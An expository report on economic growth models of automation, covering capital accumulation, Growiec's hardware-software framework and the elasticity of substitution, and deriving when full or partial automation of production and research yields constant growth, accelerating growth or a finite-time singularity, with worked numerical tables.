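# Explosive growth and finite-time singularities in economic models of automation and hardware progress

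## The growth model: hardware, software and technology

In economics, explosive growth is growth whose rate rises without bound. In some models the rate rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a finite-time singularity. Both occur in models of automation, where machines take over first the physical and then the mental work that people do in production and research.

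Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed these models and found that full automation of production, which lets machines build more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. The models differ much more on what happens afterwards. World growth rose from near zero to over two per cent a year with the Industrial Revolution. According to the survey, standard theory allows artificial intelligence (AI) to change that rate in four ways: it could fall, perhaps below zero; settle at a higher constant; rise for ever; or rise so steeply that output becomes infinite in finite time. The outcome in a given model depends on a few assumptions about how machines, people and ideas combine, which are easiest to see by starting with capital alone.

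### Growth from capital alone

Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment with which an economy produces. In most growth models it accumulates by one rule:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here K is the capital stock, Y is output per year, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K − δ. If s and δ are constant, this rate depends only on Y/K, the average output per unit of capital.

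In the model that Robert Solow published in 1956, Y/K falls as capital accumulates, because capital needs labour to work with and labour does not accumulate. Suppose that output is √(KL), there are 100 workers, people invest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With 100 units of capital, output is 100 and capital grows by 15 per cent a year. With 400 units, output is only 200 and capital grows by 5 per cent. At 1,600 units, output is 400, investment and depreciation are both 80, and growth stops. A higher rate of saving raises the level of capital at which growth stops, but growth still stops, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output than the one before, yet wears out just as fast. Lasting growth in Solow's model has to come from technology that makes each worker more effective.

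If machines can do everything workers do, no input is fixed and output is proportional to capital, so Y = BK, where B is a constant. Capital then grows at the constant rate sB − δ. With B at 0.5 and the same saving and depreciation rates as before, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year forever, without any new ideas. Textbooks call this the AK model because they write the constant as A, but here A is reserved for technology.

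### Exponential growth, rising growth and singularities

AK growth is exponential, which is to say that its percentage rate never changes. To get anything faster, Y/K has to rise over time, and one way for that to happen is feedback: a larger economy finds more ideas, and the ideas make each machine more productive. The simplest equation with such feedback is

dx/dt = x^(1+m)

where x is the size of the economy and m is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate of x is x^m. When m is below zero, the growth rate falls as x gets larger. The economy still grows without limit, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. When m equals zero, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially.

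When m is above zero, the growth rate rises with x, and the solution, starting from x₀, is

x(t) = (x₀^(−m) − mt)^(−1/m)

The bracket shrinks to zero at T* = 1/(m·x₀^m), where x becomes infinite. For example, if m = 1 and x₀ = 1, the economy doubles after half a unit of time, again after another quarter, and again after another eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. Weaker feedback delays the singularity (to ten units for m = 0.1 and the same start), but every positive m produces one.

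This equation therefore cannot produce growth that accelerates forever yet stays finite. That path requires a growth rate that rises for some reason other than a power of the economy's size. Aghion, Jones and Jones give the standard example in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Their example is a fully automated economy with Y = AK, in which technology A grows at a constant rate g set outside the model. Without depreciation, output grows at the rate g + sA. Because A grows exponentially, the growth rate eventually does too, but it is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, and a finite-time singularity a Type II explosion.

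The table shows four economies that start at size 1 with a growth rate of 1. The "steady progress" column is the capital stock in the previous example, with g and the starting value of sA both set to 1.

| Time | m = −½ | m = 0 | Steady progress | m = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 5.57 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 32.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 295 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 553 | 40,000 |
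| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | 595 | infinite |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | 194 million | no value |

Of the two accelerating economies, the one without a singularity is larger for most of the period. How fast an economy is growing at any one moment is therefore a poor guide to whether it is heading for a singularity.

"Singularity" is also used more loosely. Aghion and colleagues read the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, writing in 1993, as predicting a Type II explosion, whereas Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, seems to them to expect only Type I. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, hold that infinite output in finite time is physically impossible. They use "technological singularity" for a state in which the economy no longer needs human input, and they associate it with growth at least an order of magnitude faster than before. An AK economy could meet that description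 with a constant growth rate. "Explosive growth" doesn't require accelerating growth either. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies the term to any year in which gross world product exceeds 130 per cent of its previous maximum, so steady growth of 35 per cent a year would qualify.

Even researchers who use equations that reach infinity in finite time seldom take the infinity literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies an equation of this kind for AI software that speeds up its own development. The researchers who proposed that application treat the date of infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down rather than a forecast.

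### Hardware and software

Solow's division of inputs into capital and labour becomes awkward once some capital can think. A computer is capital by any accounting convention, but the program on it does work that used to belong to labour. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has developed a model that cuts production along a different line. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that making anything takes a physical action, which uses energy, and a set of instructions for that action, which consists of information. Whatever performs the action is hardware, X. Whatever supplies the instructions is software, S. Output is a function of the two:

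Y = F(X, S)

In a bakery, the baker's arms and the oven are hardware, while the recipe in the baker's head and the program that controls the oven are software. Output requires both. The production function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both hardware and software doubles output.

People and machines each contribute to both sides, which gives four inputs:

| | From people | From machines |
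|---|---|---|
| Hardware (X) | Physical labour, ζN | Physical capital, K |
| Software (S) | Cognitive work, AhN | Digital software, AψχK |

N is the number of workers, ζ the physical work that each can do, expressed in units of capital, and h their average skill. Of the capital stock, a share χ can run digital software. This is compute, or programmable hardware, and it includes robots as well as computers; the remaining 1 − χ consists of ordinary machines and buildings. AI skill, ψ, is a measure of how well digital software performs the tasks it attempts, and even the best possible code sets a ceiling on it. Technology, A, is the stock of useful ideas. With everything in place, the production function reads

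Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

A multiplies the whole of the second argument because any number of people and machines can use the same idea at once. Digital software grows in step with compute for a similar reason: copying a program costs next to nothing, so a program can run on every suitable machine there is. (Growiec and colleagues leave patents and licences out of account here. They also assume that raw materials, energy and data are plentiful enough never to hold production back.)

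Within each row of the table, people and machines can replace one another. A crane or a gang of labourers can lift the same load, and correct instructions produce the same result whether they come from a brain or a chip. Replacing people in the upper row is mechanization, which began on a large scale with the Industrial Revolution. Replacing them in the lower row is automation, which Growiec and colleagues date from about 1980. Older models are special cases of this one. If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, ζ and χ are both zero, and the function reduces to F(K, AhN), which is Solow's model with technology that makes workers more effective.

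For the United States between 1968 and 2019, Growiec and colleagues estimate that physical labour grew by 0.8 per cent a year, physical capital and human cognitive work by 2.8 per cent each, and digital software by 4.8 per cent. These figures are rough because the series for cognitive work and digital software both include technology, which they assumed to grow by 1.5 per cent a year, and because no statistical office records how workers divide their time between physical and mental work.

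Technology in this version of the model augments only software. A lorry that carries a bigger load on the same fuel counts as more capital rather than better capital, because someone has to build it before it can carry anything. The contrary view, that ideas also raise the work done by each existing unit of hardware, can be represented by multiplying X by A^κ, with κ between zero and one. The software-only case is κ = 0. Much will depend on whether κ can stay above zero indefinitely.

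Technology itself comes from research, which uses hardware and software as production does: laboratories and instruments on one side, scientists and their programs on the other. The new ideas that appear each year are

dA/dt = A^φ · Φ(X, S)

where Φ is a function of the same general kind as F, and φ is the knowledge spillover, the power with which existing technology raises the output of research. Aghion and colleagues place the spillover in front of the whole research function in this way. Growiec and colleagues attach it to research software only, a difference to remember when comparing numerical values from the two papers. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier. A negative φ means that they make new ones harder, as when the easy fish have already left the pond.

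### The elasticity of substitution

The model's implications for growth depend heavily on how well software can substitute for hardware. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If the price of hardware rises by one per cent relative to software, firms reduce the ratio of hardware to software they use by σ per cent. The two inputs are gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. When σ = 1, output takes the Cobb-Douglas form X^θ·S^(1−θ), where θ is hardware's share of income.

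An example shows how much hangs on the borderline. Let hardware be K and software E·K, so that E is the amount of software per unit of hardware, and give the two inputs equal weights. With σ = 0.5, the usual constant-elasticity formula becomes Y = 2XS/(X + S). Putting in the two quantities gives

Y/K = 2E/(1 + E)

which comes ever closer to 2 as E grows but never exceeds it. With Cobb-Douglas technology and equal weights, Y/K is the square root of E, which has no limit. A case of gross substitutes, σ = 2, gives (1 + √E)²/4.

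| Software per unit of hardware (E) | Y/K, σ = 0.5 | Y/K, σ = 1 | Y/K, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550.25 |

Raising software ten-thousandfold nearly doubles output in the first case and multiplies it by a hundred in the second. Software and hardware are both essential under Cobb-Douglas as well, since output is zero if either is missing. An essential input is therefore a bottleneck only if σ is below one.

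When inputs are gross complements, the scarcer one generally limits output. In Growiec and colleagues' model, F(1, S) approaches a finite number as S goes to infinity, so output cannot grow without bound unless both hardware and software do. The scarcer input's share of income also grows, because its price rises faster than its relative quantity falls. Growiec and colleagues assume gross complements throughout, reasoning that a producer can sometimes make up for poorer instructions with more materials, but only to a limited degree. Economists disagree about whether σ is below one for the economy as a whole.

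The same measure explains why capital alone could not sustain growth in Solow's economy. Growiec and Prettner note that when capital and labour are gross complements, or Cobb-Douglas as in the example of the 100 workers, lasting growth needs technology that augments labour. When they are gross substitutes, accumulation can be enough. If σ between capital and labour is 2 and the weights are equal, Y/K falls as capital accumulates but never below one quarter. An economy that invests 30 per cent of output and loses 5 per cent of its capital a year then tends towards annual growth of 2.5 per cent, even if its workforce and technology do not change. If it invested only 15 per cent, growth would stop. Substitution therefore has to be easy enough, given the rates of saving and depreciation, but not perfect.

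### The long run with full and with partial automation

Full automation means that machines can do every essential cognitive task. Capital can then grow without limit while the number of workers and their skill cannot, and the human terms become negligible beside the mechanical ones. Hardware tends towards K. Software tends towards Aψ̄χ̄K, where ψ̄ and χ̄ are the limiting values of AI skill and of the share of compute in capital. Output is approximately

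Y ≈ K · F(1, Aψ̄χ̄)

Under partial automation, at least one essential task still needs a person. Growiec and colleagues describe a task with two steps, one that an algorithm can do and one that only a human can do. People and machines may be perfect substitutes within each step, but they are complements for the task as a whole, since no amount of computing on one step can complete the other. Scarce human work therefore limits software across the economy, which tends towards γAhN, where γ is a constant, however much compute there is. Hardware still tends towards K, so output is approximately F(K, γAhN), which has the form of Solow's model with technology. In the long run, capital and output per person grow only as fast as A.

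The change from partial to full automation therefore alters what growth depends on. *The Hardware-Software Framework* (Growiec, 2025) describes this change as human thought and AI switching from complements to substitutes. Research and development has been the main engine of growth in the industrial era and so far in the digital era, but in *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?* (Growiec, 2023), accumulation takes over that role under full automation.

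Whether capital then accumulates at a constant rate depends on F(1, Aψ̄χ̄), and the numerical example applies with Aψ̄χ̄ in place of E. If σ is 0.5, Y/K approaches a limit of 2 as technology improves. The economy settles into AK growth at the rate 2s − δ, and later discoveries barely affect it. With Cobb-Douglas production and equal weights, Y/K is the square root of Aψ̄χ̄. Each doubling of technology then raises output per unit of capital by about 41 per cent, and part of that output goes into machines and laboratories that improve technology further.

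## How unbounded progress produces a singularity

The Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists have used since 1928, yields steady growth in most of their models. It yields a finite-time singularity once machines supply the software as well as the hardware, because the exponent on capital changes. Comparing an economy in which people do the thinking with one in which machines do it shows this change.

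### Cobb-Douglas technology with a fixed workforce

In an industrial economy where machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, hardware is K and software is AhN. Output is

Y = K^θ · (AhN)^(1−θ)

and output per unit of capital is

Y/K = (AhN/K)^(1−θ)

If the number of workers and their skill stay the same, Y/K depends only on the ratio of technology to capital. When technology grows faster than capital, Y/K rises, people invest more per unit of capital, and capital growth speeds up. The reverse happens when capital grows faster than technology. The economy therefore settles on a path where technology and capital grow at the same rate.

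Suppose θ is one half, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, people invest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Capital grows by 2 per cent when investment equals 7 per cent of the capital stock, which requires Y/K to be 0.35. If a burst of discovery then doubles A overnight, Y/K rises by a factor of √2, to 0.495, and the growth rate of capital jumps to 4.9 per cent. But the extra capital has no extra people to instruct it, so Y/K starts to fall again. By the time capital has caught up with technology, Y/K is back at 0.35, growth is back at 2 per cent, and the economy is twice as large as it would have been without the burst.

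It makes little difference if a larger economy also finds more ideas. Let research use the same Cobb-Douglas function as production, with no knowledge spillover (φ = 0):

dA/dt = C · K^θ · (AhN)^(1−θ)

The constant C measures how productive research is. The exponents on K and A add up to one, so doubling both capital and technology doubles the number of new ideas each year, and technology grows at the same percentage rate as before. The feedback is therefore only strong enough to sustain exponential growth.

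### Cobb-Douglas technology when machines supply the software

Under full automation, software tends towards Aψ̄χ̄K. Putting this in place of AhN gives

Y = K^θ · (Aψ̄χ̄K)^(1−θ) = (ψ̄χ̄)^(1−θ) · A^(1−θ) · K

Technology has the same exponent as before, 1 − θ. Capital now enters twice, once as hardware with exponent θ and once through software with exponent 1 − θ, so its total exponent is one. As a result K drops out of output per unit of capital:

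Y/K = (ψ̄χ̄)^(1−θ) · A^(1−θ)

With the same numbers and Y/K starting at 0.35, doubling A raises Y/K to 0.495 and the growth rate of capital to 4.9 per cent, as in the industrial economy. But here every new machine that can run software also supplies its own instructions, so accumulating capital does not lower Y/K again. A second doubling of A raises Y/K to 0.70 and capital growth to 9 per cent, and a third raises capital growth to 14.8 per cent.

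A familiar argument about replication explains the difference. Growiec and colleagues use it to justify constant returns to scale, since a second factory with the same machines, people and programs as the first should double output. The second factory can share the first one's ideas, so if ideas improve while the number of factories doubles, output more than doubles. This is true of both the industrial and the automated economy. But in the industrial economy, investment can supply a second set of machines but not a second workforce, so a shortage of people offsets the gain until full automation removes that shortage.

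Growiec favours treating hardware and software as complements, as he already did in *The Hardware–Software Model* (2019). The explosive result above comes from replacing that assumption with Cobb-Douglas in his framework.

### Gross complements with better hardware

When inputs are gross complements and progress augments only software, output per unit of capital approaches a ceiling, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5. Let a be this ceiling, the limit of F(1, S) as S goes to infinity.

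Suppose now that ideas also raise the work done by each unit of hardware, so that hardware is A^κ·K. Output under full automation is

Y = F(A^κ·K, Aψ̄χ̄K)

Because F has constant returns to scale, A^κ·K can come out in front:

Y = A^κ · K · F(1, A^(1−κ)·ψ̄χ̄)

If κ is below one, software still improves faster than hardware. The second argument of F grows without limit, F approaches a, and output tends towards

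Y ≈ a · A^κ · K

If κ equals one, hardware and software improve at the same pace, F stays constant, and output is proportional to A·K.

Growiec finds in *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?* that the growth rate rises without bound in this case. Hardware remains the bottleneck even in the distant future, because there is always more than enough software. Growiec and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop in which hardware progress relieves the scarcity of compute, and they rule it out only because they consider unlimited hardware progress physically impossible.

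### One form for both routes

Both cases have the form

Y = B · A^m · K

where B is a constant and m is the technology exponent.

| | B | m |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, software progress only | (ψ̄χ̄)^(1−θ) | 1 − θ |
| Gross complements, hardware progress too | a | κ |
| Gross complements, software progress only | a | 0 |

The last row is AK growth. The next table gives Y/K for the other two rows, with ψ̄χ̄ set to one. For the complements, it uses σ = 0.5 and equal weights.

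| Technology (A) | Complements, κ = 0.1 | Cobb-Douglas, θ = 0.9 | Complements, κ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.12 | 1.58 | 18.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5.02 | 2.51 | 198 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.96 | 3.98 | 1,998 | 1,000 |

The second and third columns share the exponent 0.1, and the last two share the exponent 0.5. Within each pair, output grows with technology at the same pace, but the economy with complements ends up with twice the output of the Cobb-Douglas economy because its B is 2 rather than 1.

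The two routes agree because a Cobb-Douglas function cannot tell better software from better hardware. Write D for ψ̄χ̄K, the quantity of digital software before technology multiplies it. Then

K^θ · (A·D)^(1−θ) = (A^((1−θ)/θ) · K)^θ · D^(1−θ)

Technology improves the software on the left and the hardware on the right, but output is the same. When θ is one half, doubling the quality of the software raises output by the same amount as doubling the quality of the hardware. A model with Cobb-Douglas technology therefore produces the effect of unlimited hardware progress even when it includes none. If hardware also improves, the exponents combine into m = 1 − θ(1 − κ), which is 0.75 when θ and κ are both one half.

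The two economies would still differ in how income is distributed. Hardware owners receive a constant share θ of output under Cobb-Douglas technology, however fast the economy grows, but with gross complements and κ below one their share approaches all of output, because hardware is always the scarcer input.

### From rising growth to a finite date

A growth rate can rise without bound and still be finite at every date, as in the earlier example of steady technological progress. A singularity requires research to speed up along with everything else. The derivation below shows how this speed-up leads to a singularity. It was worked out for this report and is not taken from Growiec's paper.

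Let machines do all research as well as all production, and let research respond to technology and capital in the same way as production does. Set φ and depreciation to zero, and let the economy divide its machines between factories and laboratories in fixed proportions, which B and C can absorb. The two equations are

dK/dt = sB · A^m · K

dA/dt = C · A^m · K

Their right-hand sides differ only by a constant. Dividing the first by the second gives

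dK/dA = sB/C

so every addition to technology comes with a fixed addition to capital. The simplest path is the one on which capital is proportional to technology throughout, K = (sB/C)·A. Substituting this into the research equation removes both K and C:

dA/dt = sB · A^(1+m)

Apart from the constant sB, this is the equation dx/dt = x^(1+m), which reaches infinity in finite time for every positive m.

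The date follows most easily from the growth rate. Let g be the growth rate of capital, which the first equation puts at sB·A^m. On the proportional path, technology also grows at the rate g. A^m therefore grows at the rate m·g, and so does g itself:

dg/dt = m · g²

Starting from g₀, the solution is

g(t) = g₀/(1 − t/T*), with T* = 1/(m·g₀)

Differentiating the solution gives m·g₀²/(1 − t/T*)², which equals m·g², as required. Output is B·A^m·K, so it grows at rate m·g + g = (1 + m)g.

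When m is zero, g is constant and T* is infinite. With the Cobb-Douglas function, m is 1 − θ, so a singularity occurs whenever software's share of income is above zero. With gross complements, one occurs whenever κ is above zero. The saving rate does not affect whether a singularity occurs, but a higher rate raises g₀ and makes it come sooner.

### How long it takes

The formula depends only on the starting growth rate of capital and the exponent. The table also shows when the growth rate has doubled, which happens halfway to T*, and how much larger output is by then.

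| Starting growth of capital | m | T* | Growth rate doubles after | Output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.1 | 333 years | 167 years | 2,048 times larger |
| 3% a year | 0.5 | 67 years | 33 years | 8 times larger |
| 30% a year | 0.1 | 33 years | 17 years | 2,048 times larger |
| 30% a year | 0.5 | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 8 times larger |

If the 3 per cent refers to output instead of capital, capital initially grows more slowly and the first two dates are later, at 367 and 100 years.

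The time remaining before the singularity is always 1/(m·g), where g is the current growth rate. An economy that starts at 3 per cent growth with m = 0.5 takes 60 years to reach 30 per cent, and then has 6.7 years left (the last row of the table). For most of the time before the singularity, its growth would not look explosive.

The growth rate is proportional to A^m, so the increase in technology needed to double it depends only on m. The increase is fourfold when m is 0.5 and 1,024-fold when m is 0.1. If m is 0.01 and growth starts at 3 per cent a year, T* is more than 3,000 years away, and output must grow by a factor of about 10^30 before the growth rate doubles. An exponent that small still produces a singularity mathematically, but for practical purposes today it is equivalent to zero. A finding that m is positive is therefore of little use without an estimate of its size.

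### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that capital starts in exact proportion to technology and never wears out, that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, and that doubling capital doubles output. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some affect the result more than others.

An economy that starts away from the proportional path still reaches a singularity, but at a different date. Dividing the two equations gives K = (sB/C)·A plus a constant, and the constant becomes negligible as A grows. With m = 0.5 and capital initially growing at 3 per cent a year, an economy on the proportional path reaches the singularity after 67 years. One that starts with twice the proportional amount of capital does more research from the outset and reaches it after 52 years, while one that starts with half takes 83.

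Depreciation delays the singularity if the rate of investment is held fixed, but brings it forward if the observed growth rate is held fixed, because observed growth is measured after depreciation. If capital grows by 3 per cent a year while 5 per cent of it wears out, investment must be adding 8 per cent. Better technology multiplies the 8 per cent and leaves the 5 per cent unchanged, so growth after depreciation rises faster than in an economy where nothing wears out. With m = 0.5 and technology also starting at 3 per cent growth, T* falls from 67 years to 47. Depreciation can prevent a singularity only if it exceeds investment at the start. Capital then shrinks, and in a sufficiently poor economy it may run down before technology has improved enough to reverse the decline.

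If new ideas become harder to find, φ is negative, and capital has to grow faster than technology to keep research going. With φ in front of the research function, K becomes proportional to A^(1−φ) for any φ below one, and the date becomes

T* = (1 − φ)/(m·g₀)

A φ of −1 doubles the wait, from 67 years to 133 in the case just used, and a φ of 0.5 halves it. Any difference between the technology exponents of research and production has the same effect as a change in φ. Even a strongly negative φ does not prevent the singularity, because the number of researchers is no longer taken as given. When machines do the research, an economy can put more machines to work on harder problems, and each solution still raises Y/K.

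Diminishing returns to capital are more serious. Land or minerals might be scarce enough that doubling all the machines raises output by less than a factor of two. Let output and research both vary with A^m·K^β, where β is below one, and set φ to zero again. Capital is still proportional to technology, and the research equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(m+β)

so there is a singularity only if m + β exceeds one. The industrial economy sits exactly on this border, with m = 1 − θ and β = θ.

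Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition of the same form in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They start from a standard model of research-driven growth, in which output is productivity times K^β and each further gain in productivity takes more research effort. Their condition replaces m with the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research input is one per cent higher. For the United States, they take a value of about 0.32 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, output grows hyperbolically, towards infinity at a finite date, as long as β is above 0.68. An automated economy could therefore reach a singularity even with considerable diminishing returns.

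Bloom's estimate of 0.32 can also be used to calculate a rough date for the singularity. It corresponds to m/(1 − φ) in the formula for T*, provided that research output in any one year is proportional to research input. If β equals one and capital initially grows at 3 per cent, the singularity is 104 years away. But the estimate comes from an economy in which people did the research, and their productivity may be a poor guide to what machines would achieve. It also covers productivity as a whole, without separating gains in software from gains in hardware. With gross complements this distinction is crucial, because only gains in hardware carry over to the long run.

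### Why progress has to be unbounded

The singularity depends on A^m rising forever. A single improvement in hardware, however large, only raises growth to a new constant rate. Growiec and colleagues imagine a "post-digital" stage in which a breakthrough such as fusion power or quantum computing brings in a new kind of programmable machine, ω times as productive as the old kind. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, Y/K approaches 2. With saving still at 20 per cent and depreciation at 5 per cent, the economy grows by 35 per cent a year before the breakthrough and doubles about every two years. If the new machines cost no more than the old ones and ω is 10, growth rises to 395 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and the economy doubles every 64 days. Growiec and colleagues are willing to call such a regime a technological singularity, although output is still finite at every date.

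The skill of AI software has a similar effect in the Cobb-Douglas economy. Better code raises ψ, and therefore Y/K, until the code can't be improved further. After that, growth can accelerate only through A. Growiec and colleagues see no limit to the number of useful ideas, although the efficiency of particular families of algorithms is limited. For some problems, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as a known function of the input size. Such limits constrain how well a program can do one thing, but they don't determine how many other things there are to discover.

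Suppose each unit of hardware can never do more than ten times the work it does today. With gross complements, abundant software and no depreciation, an economy's growth rate rises from 3 per cent to 30 per cent and stays there indefinitely. With Cobb-Douglas technology, growth keeps accelerating after hardware reaches its limit, because software alone can drive the acceleration.

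## Which kinds of automation lead to a singularity

In the derivation above, machines do all the work in both production and research. In practice, one could be automated long before the other. Factories might run without people while research still depends on human scientists, or AI might take over research while production still requires human judgement at some step.

*Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2025) compares these possibilities, assuming a constant population, gross complements and φ between zero and one. In the table, "research capital" means machines that do physical work in research, and "stagnation" means growth slows towards zero.

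| Automation | Research capital | Software progress only | Hardware progress too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full in production, research or both | With or without | Constant growth | Explosive growth |
| Partial or none | With | Constant growth | φ = 0: constant growth; φ > 0: explosive growth |
| Partial or none | Without | φ < 1: stagnation; φ = 1: constant growth | φ < 1 − κ: stagnation; φ = 1 − κ: constant growth; φ > 1 − κ: explosive growth |

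The label "explosive growth" covers economies that reach infinite output at a finite date, others that accelerate forever but whose output stays finite at every date, and one case in which growth appears to slow down. Some work on AI research uses separate terms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can speed up its own progress without more human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

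The labels and thresholds in the table are Growiec's. The growth paths and dates below are new calculations from the same model, except where the text credits him.

### Finding the scarce input

When hardware and software are gross complements, long-run output is proportional to whichever is scarcer. The number of workers and their skill are fixed, so hardware and software can grow only through technology and capital:

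| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all of it | A^κ · K | A · K |
| People limit it | A^κ | A |

Assuming that ideas improve hardware in research as well as in production reproduces Growiec's thresholds. Under this assumption, with κ between zero and one, hardware is scarcer than software if machines supply both. If machines supply the hardware but people limit the software, software is scarcer unless capital lags far behind technology.

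The number of new ideas per year is proportional to the scarcer research input times A^φ. The calculations start with φ = 0 and omit depreciation unless otherwise stated.

### Automating production alone

Suppose machines do everything in production, while research has plenty of machines but still needs human thought. Hardware is then scarce in production and human cognitive work is scarce in research:

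Y ∝ A^κ · K

dA/dt ∝ A

Technology grows at a constant rate, g_A, which depends on the number of researchers and their skill. The gross growth rate of capital, sY/K, is proportional to A^κ, so it rises at a rate of κ·g_A a year. If technology grows by 2 per cent a year and κ is 0.5, the gross growth rate of capital rises by 1 per cent of its value each year and doubles about every 69 years.

For example, suppose investment initially adds 8 per cent a year to the capital stock while 5 per cent wears out, so capital grows by 3 per cent. After 69 years, investment adds 16 per cent a year and capital grows by 11 per cent. After 139 years, investment adds 32 per cent and capital grows by 27 per cent. Output is finite at every date, as in the Type I explosion of Aghion and colleagues, but here a shortage of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate.

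Without depreciation, each doubling of the capital stock adds the same amount to the growth rate, about 0.7 percentage points in this example. In suitable units, capital follows the equation

dK/dt = κ · g_A · K · log K

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies an equation of this form for AI capabilities and gives a general test for a singularity. If dx/dt = f(x), the time x takes to grow from x₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range, and a singularity occurs only if the integral is finite. The integral is finite when f(x) = x^(1+m) for any positive m, but infinite when f(x) = x·log x.

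The production-only economy never reaches a singularity because its doubling times add up to infinity. Its growth rate rises by a fixed step with each doubling, so the time per doubling eventually falls roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum, unlike the halves, quarters and eighths in the earlier example of a singularity. Ord argues that a singularity requires the time for each trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Human researchers prevent that here, since technology takes 35 years to double however large the economy becomes.

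This result holds only if φ is exactly zero. If φ is positive, the research equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+φ)

Technology then becomes infinite after 1/(φ·g_A) years, where g_A is its initial growth rate, as long as φ is smaller than κ. With φ = 0.1 and initial growth of 2 per cent, that takes 500 years. If φ is negative, technology grows only as a power of time, and so does the growth rate of capital. With φ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5, technology eventually grows in proportion to the square of time and the growth rate of capital rises linearly, so growth accelerates forever even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

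Loss of knowledge could stop this acceleration. *Industry 4.0?* (Growiec 2023) adds a term to the research equation for knowledge that is forgotten or becomes obsolete at a constant percentage rate. With that term and a negative φ, technology stops improving once new ideas only replace the lost ones. Production is still automated, so the economy settles into AK growth. Growiec thinks the rate of loss has probably been close to zero since printed books became common, which would allow a long period of acceleration before technology stops improving.

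### Automating research alone

Now let machines do all the research while production still needs some human thought. Hardware is scarce in research and human cognitive work is scarce in production, so people invest a share of an output that is proportional to technology:

dA/dt ∝ A^κ · K

dK/dt ∝ A

Dividing the second equation by the first gives K·dK ∝ A^(1−κ)·dA. Integrating both sides, K² becomes proportional to A^(2−κ), and K to A^(1−κ/2). The research equation is then

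dA/dt ∝ A^(1+κ/2)

The exponent is above one, so there is a singularity. The calculation assumed that production has more hardware than it needs. This assumption holds because hardware, A^κ·K, grows like A^(1+κ/2), while software grows only like A.

The singularity occurs after 2/(κ·g_A) years, where g_A is again the initial growth rate of technology. With κ = 0.5 and 2 per cent growth, that is 200 years, compared with 100 years when machines also do production. Human work in production slows the supply of machines to laboratories but doesn't stop it.

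In the model, output can become infinite even though every product still needs some human thought, because technology multiplies human cognitive work without limit, so a fixed number of people can put any number of ideas to use. This assumption is doubtful. *Industry 4.0?* itself mentions that a growing stock of knowledge may become harder to access because of the cognitive limits of the human brain. If technology could raise workers' effectiveness only up to some limit, production would reach a limit too. The laboratories would then get no more machines, and there would be no singularity in output.

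Automated research therefore depends on two feedback loops. Ideas improve research directly, and they raise the output that pays for more laboratories. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors and find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The formula 2/(κ·g_A) gives six years with κ = 0.5 only if technology across the whole economy initially grows by about 67 per cent a year. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress, which has been far faster than progress in the wider economy.

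Automated laboratories can also cope with some worsening of the search for ideas. With φ included, the research equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+(κ+φ)/2)

so a singularity occurs whenever φ is above −κ. If κ is 0.5, a φ of −0.4 still allows one. An economy that automates only production would not reach a singularity with any negative φ, because it cannot make up for harder problems by adding researchers. The fully automated economy, as shown earlier, reaches one however negative φ is.

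### Partial automation in both sectors

If both production and research have at least one essential task that needs a person, human cognitive work is scarce in both. With machines in the laboratories and φ = 0,

Y ∝ A

dA/dt ∝ A

Technology, capital and output all grow at the same constant rate. Growiec gives this rate as γ·b·h·N, where b is the number of new ideas per unit of research software when hardware is abundant. Doubling either the number of people (N) or their skill (h) would double the rate.

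Neither the saving rate nor κ appears in the expression. Hardware could improve without limit and the long-run growth rate would stay the same, because laboratories and factories would already have more hardware than their people could direct. If progress instead augments only software, hardware and software grow at the same rate, and investment affects that rate. In *R&D Capital*, Growiec (2022) describes research and the accumulation of research machinery as a dual engine that can sustain steady growth even if the population is constant.

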